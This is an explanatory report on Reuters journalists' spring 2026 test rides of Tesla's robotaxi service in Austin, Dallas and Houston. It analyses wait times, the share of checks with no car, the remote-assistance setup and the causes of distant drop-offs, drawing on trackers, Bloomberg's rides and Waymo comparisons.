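# Reuters test rides of Tesla robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston, May 2026

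## What had Tesla launched in Texas by April 2026?

On May 12, 2026, the news agency Reuters published *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, about its journalists' attempts to get around Austin, Dallas and Houston in Tesla's robotaxis, cars that drive themselves and carry paying passengers. The journalists described long waits, periods when the app offered no car, and rides in Dallas that ended far from where the passenger wanted to go. Dallas and Houston had had the service for less than four weeks.

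Tesla uses the name Robotaxi for both the cars and the ride-hailing service, which it opened in Austin in June 2025. By the spring of 2026, Tesla had spent ten months building up the Austin service, with employees riding along in most of the cars. It opened the Dallas and Houston services in a single weekend, in small zones and with nobody in the front seats.

### How a ride works

The app works much like Uber's. A rider signs in with a Tesla account and types in a destination. The app shows an estimated fare and a quoted wait, which is the estimated number of minutes until a car arrives, and the rider confirms. The actual wait can be longer or shorter. When the car comes, the rider checks its license plate against the one in the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start Ride". According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* page, a guide for riders, the car stays at the pickup point for seven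 minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the trip. Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, an earlier version of the guide from January 2026, has much the same steps, but at that time the app ran only on iPhones and the service operated only in Austin.

Sometimes the app gives no wait time. It may instead show a message that demand is high or that no rides are available nearby, and the rider can only try again. Availability, the share of checks on which the app offers a car, is therefore a separate measure from wait time.

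The app accepts a trip only if both the pickup and the destination are inside the service area, or geofence, that Tesla draws on a map. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026) reported that the service still shut down in the rain and that Houston averages more than 100 rainy days a year.

Until September 2026, every robotaxi was a Model Y, a sport utility vehicle that Tesla also sells to the public. The robotaxis run on a version of Full Self-Driving, the driving software that Tesla offers its customers. A human driver must supervise the customers' version at all times, and Tesla states in the small print that the software does not make the car autonomous. The robotaxis navigate with cameras alone. Tesla's main rival, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also uses lasers and radar.

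A Tesla safety monitor sits in the car to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Another employee, a remote support agent, works from an office, talks to riders through the car's speakers and microphone, and can also assist the car. Tesla calls a ride unsupervised when no employee is in the car, although remote agents are still available.

Accounts differ on where the monitors sit. At the Austin launch they sat in the front passenger seat, and Reuters still reported them there in May 2026. Electrek reported them in the driver's seat in April, as did Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*. The difference matters because a monitor in the driver's seat can steer and brake as in any other car.

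The fullest description of the remote work comes from Tesla. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent the makers of self-driving vehicles a list of questions about their remote staff, and Karen Steakley (2026), a public policy director at Tesla, answered in a letter dated March 26. By her account the agents, whom Tesla calls remote assistance operators, watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. Either the rider or the driving software can ask for help. With a rider the agent simply talks. For the car, the agent can:

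- give advice or change the planned path;
- nudge the car a short distance forward or back at low speed;
- lock or unlock the doors, or reboot the car's systems;
- change the destination or a point along the way.

If none of this works, the agent may drive the car directly. He can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits him to 10 mph. Tesla reserves this for a car stuck in a bad spot, so that nobody has to wait for a first responder or a Tesla field worker to move it. Citing Wired, Dnistran reports in *Tesla’s Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston* that six other developers told Markey their remote staff never drive the vehicles.

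It is less clear how closely Tesla watches the cars between requests. Electrek wrote that Tesla staff supervise all of them remotely, which suggests more constant monitoring than just responding to requests. Markey had also asked how often agents step in. Steakley didn't answer that in her letter, and she cited trade secrets for the information she left out.

Riders can reach an agent by tapping "Support" on the car's touchscreen or in the app. The "Pull Over" button makes the car stop at the nearest safe place. An agent then calls in through the screen, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*.

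### Ten months in Austin

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service on June 22, 2025 with 10 or 12 cars, a flat fare of $4.20 and a person in each passenger seat "in case of trouble" (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). Tesla limited rides to invited customers, largely its prominent online supporters, and ran the cars in South Austin from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. The zone left out the airport. It covered about 20 square miles at first and grew in steps to about 245 by April 2026.

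The monitors stayed in every car for seven months. In December 2025 Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside, and on January 22, 2026 he announced the first passenger rides without a monitor. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote that day that "a few" unsupervised cars would join the existing fleet and that their share would rise over time (Claims Journal, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* cited video of black Teslas, with monitors inside, closely following the unsupervised cars. Musk indirectly acknowledged the practice on Tesla's January 28 earnings call, when he said, according to MarketBeat, that the service had recently begun running without a chase car.

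From then on a rider in Austin might get either kind of car. Most still carried a monitor in April.

Tesla has offered rides in the Bay Area since 2025, but with a driver in every car, and as of January 2026 it had not applied for the California permit to test without a driver. Some articles list San Francisco as another robotaxi city, but Reuters included only the three in Texas.

### The announcement of April 18

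Tesla announced its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston on X on Saturday, April 18, 2026. Its robotaxi account posted "Robotaxi now rolling out in Dallas & Houston", and Musk reposted it and invited people to try the service. The announcement included two maps of the new service areas and video of Model Ys driving in the two cities with no one in the front seats.

Tesla did not disclose the number of cars or the prices, as Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) noted. It also gave no date for enlarging the zones. Riders and outsiders supplied some of this information within days. EVWire recorded an early fare of $6.15 for 2.25 miles (roughly $2.70 a mile), and a Dallas rider paid about $18 for about 11 miles (roughly $1.60 a mile). Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts robotaxis from riders' sightings, had found only one or two cars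 in each city.

For a few days it was also uncertain whether monitors would ride in the cars. The videos showed empty front seats, but promotional clips are weak evidence about the ordinary service. Electrek expected monitors in the Houston cars, and Dnistran wrote on April 20 that the matter was unclear. Tesla settled it on Wednesday, April 22, when it published its first-quarter results. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists "unsupervised" rides in Dallas and Houston among the company's achievements. Its table of cities gives Austin, Dallas and Houston the same status, "Ramping Unsupervised", although most of the Austin cars still had an employee on board.

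Joann Muller, a transportation correspondent at Axios, found it interesting that the launch came four days before Tesla's results, when the company would want to show investors progress. The launch itself was no surprise, since Tesla had said in January that it meant to open both cities in the first half of the year, according to Mahoning Matters' *Tesla Adds Two Unsupervised Robotaxi Cities as It Pushes Beyond EVs* (2026).

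### Two small zones

The Dallas zone covered all of downtown and several areas to the north, including Highland Park, a separate town surrounded by Dallas. It connected places that people commonly travel between. The Houston zone was nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, in suburban Harris County, and covered Jersey Village, Willowbrook and five and a half miles of a road called FM 1960. A visitor staying in downtown Houston could not use the service, and a resident of Jersey Village could use it only for errands close to home. Tesla did not reply when Axios asked about its Houston operations, so its reason for starting in the suburbs is unknown.

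Reports put the Dallas and Houston zones at between 24 and 31 square miles each, based on outsiders' measurements of the maps. For Houston, Axios gave about 24 square miles, citing Robotaxi Tracker, and Electrek gave about 25, citing users' analysis of the map. Estimates for Dallas vary more. Axios, again citing the tracker, called it about the same size as Houston, while Dnistran took a figure of 31 square miles from a tracking site and Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) gives 30. A square zone would be five miles on a side at 25 square miles and about five and a half at 31, a difference that does not affect the later test rides.

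The Miami Herald calculated from these figures that the zones were equal to less than 10 percent of Dallas's area and less than 4 percent of Houston's. The shares of the cities actually covered are slightly smaller, because the zones include Highland Park and Jersey Village, which are separate municipalities.

Robotaxi services normally start with a small zone in a new city. Tesla began with 20 square miles in Austin, and Waymo opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on February 24, 2026 with zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Tesla's Houston launch differed in its location. Waymo's Houston zone, which Axios put at 23 square miles in April, was no bigger than Tesla's, but it contained downtown and the inner neighborhoods of Montrose and the Heights.

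Access was wider than at the Austin launch. Tesla said anyone in the Houston zone with the app could hail a ride without an invitation, so reporters could test the service as ordinary customers.

### Starting without monitors

Tesla had removed employees from its Austin cars gradually. It first put a monitor in every car, then tested cars with nobody inside, then carried passengers in a few cars with another Tesla close behind, and finally dropped the chase cars. Tesla skipped this sequence in Dallas and Houston, at least for paying passengers.

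This makes the cars more dependent on their software. A monitor can see a problem developing, act at once, and explain to a puzzled passenger what is happening. If Steakley's description is complete, a remote agent steps in only after the car or the rider requests help, and cannot drive the car faster than 10 mph. The car has to handle everything that happens at normal road speed by itself. The agents were also far away. In March, Tesla had assistance centers in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, but none in the two cities where it was about to launch.

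Tesla's argument for launching this way is that its system is general. Musk has said that the technology "works anywhere", and he has criticized Waymo for mapping each new city in high definition and testing there at length before it takes passengers. If he is right, the months in Austin also helped prepare the system for Dallas, and a second round of monitors would have added little. In its first-quarter update, Tesla also mentioned testing and permitting as groundwork for new cities. With so few cars on the road, any weakness in the software would affect few people.

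The doubt concerns local peculiarities, such as an oddly worded sign or an exit that comes up too soon. Chris Ramos, a Tesla fan in Dallas, ran into both on the first weekend, and the Miami Herald described the videos he posted of his ride. His car drove smoothly through much of the city, but it waited at a red light where it could have turned right, while a driver behind it honked. It then missed an exit, entered a highway where traffic was moving at 80 to 90 mph, and slowed down to look for a place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later. Later, the car circled a hotel five times until support staff took over, and they needed several minutes to get it to the right place. At one point the agent asked Ramos whether he could change the destination on his own screen.

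One ride, posted because it was eventful, is little evidence of how often such things happened, but it gives an idea of what the missing monitor would have been for. On the highway, Ramos had no employee beside him, and the voice link that was supposed to take the employee's place had just cut out.

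## How long did the Reuters reporters wait, and how often was there no car?

Chris Ramos got a car on the first weekend, but the Reuters reporters who tried the service that spring often could not. In Dallas, a reporter timed a trip from the first request to the destination. In Houston, another reporter tried to take two rides in one evening. In Austin, a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April. These checks are the article's only basis for estimating how often a rider would find a car. Reuters credits the reporting to Norihiko Shirouzu in Dallas, Sheila Dang in Houston and Evan Garcia in Austin.

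### A five-mile trip in Dallas

The Dallas reporter wanted to go from the Southern Methodist University campus to Dallas City Hall, about five miles south on a major freeway, a drive that usually takes 20 minutes. He made his first request at 4:55 p.m. on a Monday, and the app showed a message about "high service demand". He kept trying for the next half hour and got either the same message or one saying no rides were available nearby. After 36 minutes the app offered a car, with a quoted wait of 19 minutes.

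Reuters gives the length of each stage of the trip but only one clock time, 4:55. The other times below are reconstructed by adding up the stages.

| Stage | Minutes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, with no car on offer | 36 | 4:55 to 5:31 |
| Quoted wait for the car | 19 | 5:31 to 5:50 |
| Drive to a parking lot | nearly 35 | 5:50 to 6:25 |
| Walk from the parking lot to City Hall | 15 | 6:25 to 6:40 |
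| Total | about 105 | 4:55 to 6:40 |

The total fits Reuters' summary that the trip took nearly two hours. The pickup is the least certain step because 19 minutes was the app's estimate, and the article does not give the actual arrival time. A late pickup, or a few minutes spent getting in and out, would bring the total closer to two hours.

At about the time of the first request, Uber estimated an 8-minute wait and a 22-minute ride. An Uber passenger would have reached City Hall at around 5:25, six minutes before Tesla's app offered the reporter a car. Uber's times were also estimates, and rush-hour traffic could have made the trip longer, but hardly by 75 minutes, the difference between the two trips.

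Waiting accounted for 47 of the 75 extra minutes, because the reporter spent about 55 minutes getting a Tesla and would have spent 8 getting an Uber. The Tesla's route on surface streets added another 13 minutes, and the walk from the drop-off added 15. If the Tesla had driven as fast as an Uber and stopped at the door, the trip would still have taken about 77 minutes. The reporter covered the five miles at an average of just under 3 mph, a normal walking pace.

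The 36 minutes of searching were also worse than a quoted 36-minute wait, because a rider with an estimate can decide whether to accept it and can do something else until the car comes. At 5:15 the reporter had no estimate. He had to keep checking the app, not knowing whether a car would be available soon or not at all that evening.

The trip to City Hall was probably not typical in every respect. The reporter made it at rush hour, when more people want rides and each ride takes longer. He also booked at least two other rides in Dallas, but the article doesn't give their wait times. If those were short, the City Hall trip had the longest wait of three or more rides.

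A little outside evidence suggests that gaps in the Dallas service were common in its first days. On Sunday, April 19, about 24 hours after the launch, Electrek looked at data that Robotaxi Tracker had collected by querying the app at points in the new zones. The data, which covered only the opening weekend, showed no cars available in Dallas or Houston at that moment and very few since the launch.

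### One evening in Houston

The Houston reporter went out on a weeknight and completed one ride. When she tried to book a second, the app showed the same car, 13 minutes away, and later canceled the booking. She looked for another car for 30 minutes, found none and ordered an Uber.

She lost at least half an hour. Her evening can't be fully timed because Reuters does not say how long she waited for the first ride or how much of the 13 minutes had passed when the app canceled the second. With so few cars in the zone, it is understandable that the same one came back.

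The app showed the reporter a wait of 13 minutes, but the ride was cancelled and the car never came. If she had recorded only what the app showed, the ride would have gone into the data as a fairly good result. Any statistic about wait times can hide cancellations like this one.

The evening in Houston is nearly worthless as a measure of how often the service worked there. One completed ride from two bookings is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The same problem applies to Dallas, where the article has only one timed trip. The rides show that a paying customer in Dallas could spend 36 minutes looking for a car and that a customer in Houston could lose a car she had already booked, but they are too few to show whether such problems affect one rider in three or one in ten.

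The reporters' experiences make it unlikely that long gaps with no car available were very rare. Reuters describes at least three bookings in Dallas and two in Houston, and on at least two of these five occasions the reporter had no car available for half an hour or more. If only one booking in 20 ran into such a gap, the chance of two or more in five bookings would be about 2%. This calculation assumes that the article left out no smoother bookings and that the bookings were independent, which is doubtful for two made by the same person on the same evening. The result is therefore only a reason to doubt that the reporters were simply unlucky.

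### Three weeks of checks in Austin

The Austin test was designed to answer a different question. The reporter there spread the eight daily checks from morning through evening. Reuters reports three results:

- the wait exceeded 15 minutes about half of the time;
- the wait was at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks;
- in 27% of cases no car was available.

The reporter's eight scheduled checks a day are much better evidence than a few rides, because they include the quiet middle of the morning and the days when everything worked. Someone who opens the app only when he needs a ride will tend to do so at busy hours and will remember the bad days.

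Reuters doesn't give the number of checks. Eight a day for 21 days makes 168 if the reporter missed none, and 27% of 168 is about 45 checks without a car. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the result by several points. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share observed and n is the number of checks. With p = 0.27 and n = 168 it comes to 6.7 percentage points, so the share of time without a car was roughly between 20% and 34%. If the reporter worked only on weekdays, there were about 120 checks and the range is 19% to 35%, which is nearly the same.

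Both ranges are too narrow because the formula assumes the checks were independent, and they were not. If the app has no car at ten in the morning because half the fleet is out of service, it is more likely than usual to have none at noon. Tesla was also still shutting the service down in the rain, so one wet day could have produced several of the 45 empty checks.

Statisticians correct for this by estimating the equivalent number of independent checks. With eight checks a day, they divide the total by 1 + 7r, where r is the correlation between checks on the same day. Nobody outside Reuters can calculate r, but 0.2 would not be unusual. The divisor would then be 2.4, so the 168 checks would be equivalent to about 70 independent ones, and the range would widen to between 17% and 37%. Even at 17%, a rider would have found no car on about one attempt in six, in a city where Tesla had been running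 the service for ten months.

The checks also don't show how long the gaps lasted. Eight checks between morning and evening are roughly two hours apart, so a check that found no car might have fallen in a five-minute gap, which a rider would barely notice, or in one that lasted most of the afternoon. The article gives a length only for the two half-hour gaps in Dallas and Houston, which had far fewer cars than Austin.

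### The chance of a car within 15 minutes

A person deciding whether to rely on the service would probably like to know the chance of getting a car within, say, 15 minutes. The Austin results don't quite show this, because Reuters does not say whether the shares for long waits include the checks on which there was no car.

Readers can interpret the figures in three ways, with quite different results. The table gives each share as a percentage of all checks.

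| Treatment of the no-car checks | Car within 15 minutes | Over 15 but under 25 | 25 minutes or more | No car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not among the long waits | 23% | just under 25% | just over 25% | 27% |
| Left out of the wait figures altogether | 37% | about 18% | about 18% | 27% |
| Counted as long waits | 50% | up to 23% | a few percent at most | 27% |

The share of checks that found a car within 15 minutes depends on how the reporter counted the 27% that found no car. If those were separate from the half of all checks that showed a wait of more than 15 minutes, the share is 23%. If he calculated the wait figures only from the 73% of checks that found a car, the share is half of those, or 36.5% of the total. If he counted a check without a car as a wait of more than 15 minutes, the share is 50%.

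The 50% result is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the article. If it were right, the 27% of checks with no car would account for nearly all of the "more than one-quarter" with waits of at least 25 minutes, so the app would almost never have quoted a wait that long. Yet Reuters writes that customers in Austin sometimes face waits of more than half an hour. It is also a little odd to say that a check with no car had a wait time. The choice between 23% and 37% is harder. Reuters gives the 25-minute figure as a share of "checks", which suggests that it used all of them and favors 23%, but a reader could reasonably take it the other way.

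This uncertainty is larger than the one from the sample size. The results are 27 points apart, while the simple margin of error on any of them is 6 to 8 points. Reuters could remove the uncertainty by publishing the log or adding one sentence to the article. Until then, it is safest to say that the chance of a car within 15 minutes was no better than about even, and was probably closer to one in three or one in four.

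Fifteen minutes is a lenient standard for a ride-hailing service. Rani Molla reported in Sherwood News that Obi, a ride-comparison app, analyzed more than 94,000 simulated requests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November and December 2025. The average wait was about three to six minutes for Uber, Lyft and Waymo, and nearly 16 minutes for Tesla's service there, which had a driver at the wheel.

### Quoted and actual waits

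The Austin wait times are almost certainly estimates made by Tesla's software, not measured waits. The reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks. To measure actual waits, he would have had to book a car at all 168 checks, or at least at the 120 or so when the app offered one, and wait for it to arrive.

Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* page explains one reason such estimates can be wrong. A quoted wait of six minutes can mean that an idle car is six minutes away. It can also mean that a car will finish another passenger's ride in four minutes and then need two more to reach the new rider, or that an empty car is already on its way to a new position and will pass the rider. If the car is still carrying someone else and it circles the block looking for a turn, or its passenger is slow to get out, the next rider waits longer than the app estimated.

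A quoted wait also doesn't guarantee a ride. The Houston reporter's 13-minute wait ended in a cancellation. For these reasons, the share of attempts in Austin that would have ended in a ride is probably lower than 73%, the share of checks that showed an available car.

The quoted wait can also be too long. A car may arrive early because another rider cancels, and someone who sees a 25-minute wait may find a 10-minute one by trying again soon after. Neither Reuters nor anyone else has published a comparison of quoted and actual waits for a large number of Tesla's rides. Tesla must have the data, since its system records when a rider books and when the car arrives. The company did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

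### Robotaxi Tracker's measurements

Robotaxi Tracker has the largest collection of wait times for the Austin service outside Tesla. In December 2025, its creator, Ethan McKanna, then an engineering student at Texas A&M University, described his method for Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* (2025). He had worked out how Tesla's app requests a wait estimate from the company's servers and written a program that made the same request every five minutes for about ten locations in Tesla's service areas. The program counted a location as available if the servers returned a number of minutes, and as unavailable if they returned "high service demand" or any other error.

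This is the same kind of measurement as the Reuters log, but the program makes a round every five minutes, or 288 a day, compared with the reporter's eight checks. Its results were much worse for Tesla. In the week before Electrek's article, the Austin service was unavailable about 60% of the time. In February 2026, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* reported that the service had been available for only 19% of its operating hours over the previous 48 hours. Two months later, the Reuters reporter found a car on 73% of his checks.

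The gap between 19% and 73% is too large to be sampling error. One of several possible reasons for it is that the figures cover different hours. The Austin service has run around the clock since December 11, 2025, and Robotaxi Tracker has included the night in its figures since then, while the Reuters reporter checked only from morning through evening. If few cars are out overnight, the tracker's average will be lower. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even if a car was available 73% of the time for 15 hours a day and never during the other nine, the average over 24 hours would still be about 46%.

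The locations probably differ too. McKanna's program weights every sampling point equally, and the site's page of current waits shows availability as a percentage of these points. Ten points spread over Austin's 245 square miles would each represent an area about as large as the entire Houston zone. A few available cars near downtown may be enough to serve someone there, while points at the edge of the zone have no car available. Reuters does not say where its reporter was when he checked. If he was usually in the city center, he would have found better service than the average across the sampling points.

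The sample also covers only two days, although readings every five minutes add up to perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 across all the points. If it rained on one of those days, or Tesla was updating its software, that would affect thousands of readings. Three weeks with eight checks a day give a better estimate of a normal month than 48 hours with thousands of checks. Electrek, whose articles on the robotaxis are strongly critical, also chose which 48 hours to report on.

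Finally, the service may have improved. McKanna's weekly summaries suggest it did, although their headlines give no percentages. In his *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Feb 27, 2026)*, Austin was the most constrained of the markets he compared, including cities served by Waymo and by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The headlines listed with Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* show an uneven recovery over the next six weeks. Tesla rebounded in both of its markets at the start of March. Later that month Austin had the weakest change of any market, and a week after that it "rebounded sharply". It improved again in the April 10 update, when the Reuters reporter may already have been at work.

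The February figure does not contradict the Reuters log, but it is not a substitute for it. Electrek used it as one. At the end of April, Electrek wrote in *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* that the cars were operating less than 30% of the time, citing its own reporting from February. On May 12, in *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck*, it gave availability as "below 20%" and wrote that Reuters had documented "near-zero vehicle availability" in the three cities. The same article correctly repeats the Reuters finding that no car was available on 27% of the Austin checks, so one was available on 73%.

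A continuous record through the spring would have settled much of this, but the record ended before the end of May. By then, Robotaxi Tracker's *Live wait times* carried a notice that its tracking of Tesla was down "because the provider is blocking data collection". A company may have ordinary reasons to stop a program from querying its servers every few minutes, such as server load or its terms of use, but Tesla has not given a reason. Outsiders lost their only automated measure of waits in Austin within weeks of the Reuters article, and Tesla did not publish a replacement.

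McKanna spent the summer of 2026 as an intern with Tesla's robotaxi team, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, which cites The Verge. The internship is a reason for care with the counts he published after that summer. The wait data from December to April predate it and were unfavorable to Tesla.

### Bloomberg's rides in Austin

With the tracker blocked, Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026) provided the next check on the Reuters findings. It appeared on June 10, and the trade magazine Insurance Journal reprinted it the next day. A Bloomberg reporter had tested the Austin service occasionally over the preceding weeks, so all or most of the rides took place after those in the Reuters log.

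The reporter in Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) had much the same experience. She frequently met waits of up to 30 minutes, and periods when the app showed "high service demand" and would not accept a booking. The article gives no count of checks or failed attempts, so there is no percentage to compare with Reuters' 27%. Still, two reporters from competing agencies, working separately, found the same two problems in the same city, which makes it less likely that April was an unusually bad month.

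Bloomberg did count safety monitors, and found them on three of ten rides. In April, Axios had reported that only about a dozen of more than 40 cars in Austin were fully driverless, which would put a monitor in roughly seven of ten. If that share had still been accurate and each ride had been a random draw from the fleet, the chance of finding monitors on three or fewer of ten rides would have been about 1%. The rides weren't really random draws, since the same car may turn up repeatedly in one neighborhood. Even so, Tesla seems to have taken monitors out of many cars between April and June, and riders were still waiting up to half an hour.

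One driverless car arrived at a Tesla showroom to pick up a reporter but did not start after the reporter got in. The screen displayed red bars and a message to contact support, and the remote agent advised the reporter to hail another ride, which was 13 minutes away. Anyone checking the app that day would have recorded an available car and a wait in minutes, but not the failed ride.

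## Why were riders dropped far from where they were going?

Riders who did get a car could still end up far from their destination. In Dallas, the robotaxi the reporter had booked to City Hall stopped at a parking lot 15 minutes' walk away. When he pressed the car's support button, an agent told him the area was "restricted" and said, "We're still in the beta version." Reuters pointed out that City Hall was inside the service area on the map Tesla had posted on social media in April.

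The reporter also booked rides to two other places downtown, and both times the app showed a drop-off point about a 15-minute walk from the destination. On a ride to a farmers' market, probably one of these two, the car dropped him off across a freeway from the market. The suggested walking route ran under overpasses, where there was trash and a smell of urine.

A fifteen-minute walk is about three quarters of a mile. Many people can walk that far, but a passenger with heavy luggage or a bad knee might find the ride useless.

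The cars also took roundabout routes. On the way to City Hall, the car used surface streets instead of North Central Expressway, the main road from the university to downtown. On another ride, the car repeatedly missed a left turn beside a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. Four times it drove straight on, circled the block by turning right and came back to the same place. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and soon afterward the car made the turn. Reuters does not say whether the attendant intervened.

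### How the software picks a route and a stopping place

Tesla has said little about how its software chooses where to drop riders off, but research on robotaxi networks and Waymo's pages for riders give a good idea of the general procedure.

The operator first decides which roads its cars may use. Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, describe this decision mathematically. They represent a city as a network of road segments, each with a travel time, and the operator selects part of the network for its cars. The travel time of a route p is the sum of the times of its segments e:

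T(p) = Σ T(e)

The operator can also limit how many times something undesirable occurs on a route. Li and Zardini use the example of left turns, because they are a rough measure of risk. The software then looks for the fastest route that stays on permitted roads and within the limits. Closing a road can never make that route faster, and can make it much slower if the road was the only direct connection.

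An operator can close a whole area in the same way, even inside its service area. The app may then accept an address that the car is not allowed to reach, and the ride ends at the nearest permitted point. This would explain the trip to City Hall. The closed area need not be large. A circle with a radius of three quarters of a mile covers about 1.8 square miles, or 6 to 7 percent of the Dallas zone, but if it lay over downtown, it would affect many of the trips people most want to make.

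The car also needs a legal and safe place to stop. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Waymo's vans in the suburbs of Phoenix pulled up only where it was legal and Waymo considered it safe. On its help page for riders, Waymo lists construction, traffic, cyclists, parked cars, bus stops and red curbs among the things that can keep a car from stopping at the exact spot.

When several spots remain, the software must balance extra driving against extra walking. A Waymo product manager told Tech Brew (2023) that route choice depends on traffic and on which side of the road the passenger wants to get out, among other things. Stopping across the street may save the car a trip around the block, but the passenger has to cross. Waymo's app shows the walking time in the trip summary, and the rider can move the stop on the map before requesting the car.

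Human drivers work out where to stop largely by looking and talking. Uber advises drivers and passengers to agree on a stop by messaging before the trip and talking briefly near the destination. A robotaxi passenger usually can't do that. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026), one of 18 passengers interviewed in China described choosing a stop in the app that turned out to be beside 200 meters of guardrail. He couldn't ask the robotaxi to go a little further, so he had to walk along the road with cars passing next to him.

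### Similar trouble with other robotaxis

Waymo tells riders in its *Fully autonomous FAQs* that they may have to get out in a store's parking lot instead of at the front door. Digital Trends reported that passengers in its minivans around Phoenix complained years ago of "weird drop-offs, circuitous routes, and shaky driving", although they gave 70% of their rides five stars. Fortune (2025) described a Waymo that circled eight times with a passenger who was trying to catch a flight. The support agent told him she could not control the car.

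Riders of the Chinese services had longer walks. One passenger told Deng and He that reaching a fixed pickup point could take 10 or even 20 minutes. Another said his car had stopped 30 to 50 meters past the drop-off point. A third complained that the robotaxi drove perhaps another kilometer to make a legal U-turn where a taxi driver would make an illegal one.

Like Tesla's passengers in Dallas, Waymo's could not have taken North Central Expressway in the spring. Waymo had offered freeway rides only in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami before it paused them in May, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026) on August 4 that it would soon begin driverless testing on Dallas freeways.

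The drop-offs are harder to compare. Waymo's help page describes the walk as short, and 15 minutes is not short, but the page doesn't show how far passengers usually walk. Without figures on this from both companies, nobody can say how much worse Tesla's drop-offs were on average.

### Excess caution, unsafe software or bad maps

Musk had offered an explanation on April 22, three weeks before the Reuters article, when an analyst asked which safety measures Tesla relied on as it expanded the service. Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) quotes him as saying that much of what limited wider deployment was "not safety issues, but convenience issues". He said the cars got "paranoid" and stuck, and Insurance Journal quotes him as adding that this happened because they were "programmed for maximum safety". In other words, the software stops or gives up where a human would keep driving.

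Musk gave several examples. Cars hesitated at railroad crossings and at traffic lights with ambiguous signals. In Austin, a line of robotaxis could not turn left because a Waymo had crashed into a bus, and they waited for the bus to move. Cars also got into "infinite loops", in which they tried to turn into a road under construction, went around the block and tried again. On the same call, Elluswamy said Tesla was working on the problem of drop-offs at "slightly incorrect locations". Fortune (2025) had already reported far-off pickup locations on the first day of the Austin service.

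Electrek argued on the day of the Reuters article that these were really safety problems. In its view, Tesla keeps the cars off certain roads and out of certain areas because it does not trust the software there, and has them use surface streets because mistakes at low speed do less harm. Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, similarly told Bloomberg that Musk's examples were likely signs that the technology was not ready.

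Electrek also blames Tesla's reliance on cameras for the lack of highway driving. This part of the argument is weaker, because Waymo's cars have lasers and radar as well as cameras, and Waymo still had to close freeways to them. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day because of these incidents, changed the software and began to resume freeway trips on June 25. The episode supports Electrek's broader point that operators close roads where their software has failed.

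Mapping or routing faults may explain some of the distant drop-offs. On the launch weekend, Chris Ramos's car tried to drop him 2.6 miles from his destination, according to the Miami Herald, and his 11-mile ride took 54 minutes. In his posts, he blamed Tesla's navigation and map data. Limited data on stopping may also contribute. After visiting Tesla's Texas factory, Morgan Stanley analysts noted that the company has less data from customers' cars on pickups and drop-offs than on driving, although they saw improvement (Molla, in *Morgan Stanley says robotaxis could help Tesla sell more cars*).

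A rider could partly tell these causes apart by comparing what the app shows with what the car does and by repeating the trip.

| What to check | Tesla has closed the area | The car is too hesitant | The map or routing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off point shown at booking | Far from the destination | At the destination | Depends on the error |
| Repeated trips to one address | Same result until Tesla reopens the area | Varies with traffic | Same result until Tesla corrects the error |
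| Trips to nearby addresses | Same problem | Mostly no problem | Mostly no problem |

The distant drop-offs in downtown Dallas seem to have been caused by a closure. The app showed the distant stops in advance on two bookings, several destinations had the same problem, and the agent called the area restricted. A map error could cause one bad drop-off, but it would be unlikely to cause three with walks of about the same length.

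Closing downtown does not settle the argument between Musk and Electrek, because Tesla might have done it to stop its cars from blocking traffic or to stop them from hitting someone. If the same software could drive there after Tesla reopened the area, without more crashes or more interventions to prevent them, the closure was excess caution. If Tesla had to improve the software first, Electrek was right about the cause. Outsiders would need Tesla's records to check this, and Tesla had asked regulators to redact all information about its crashes.

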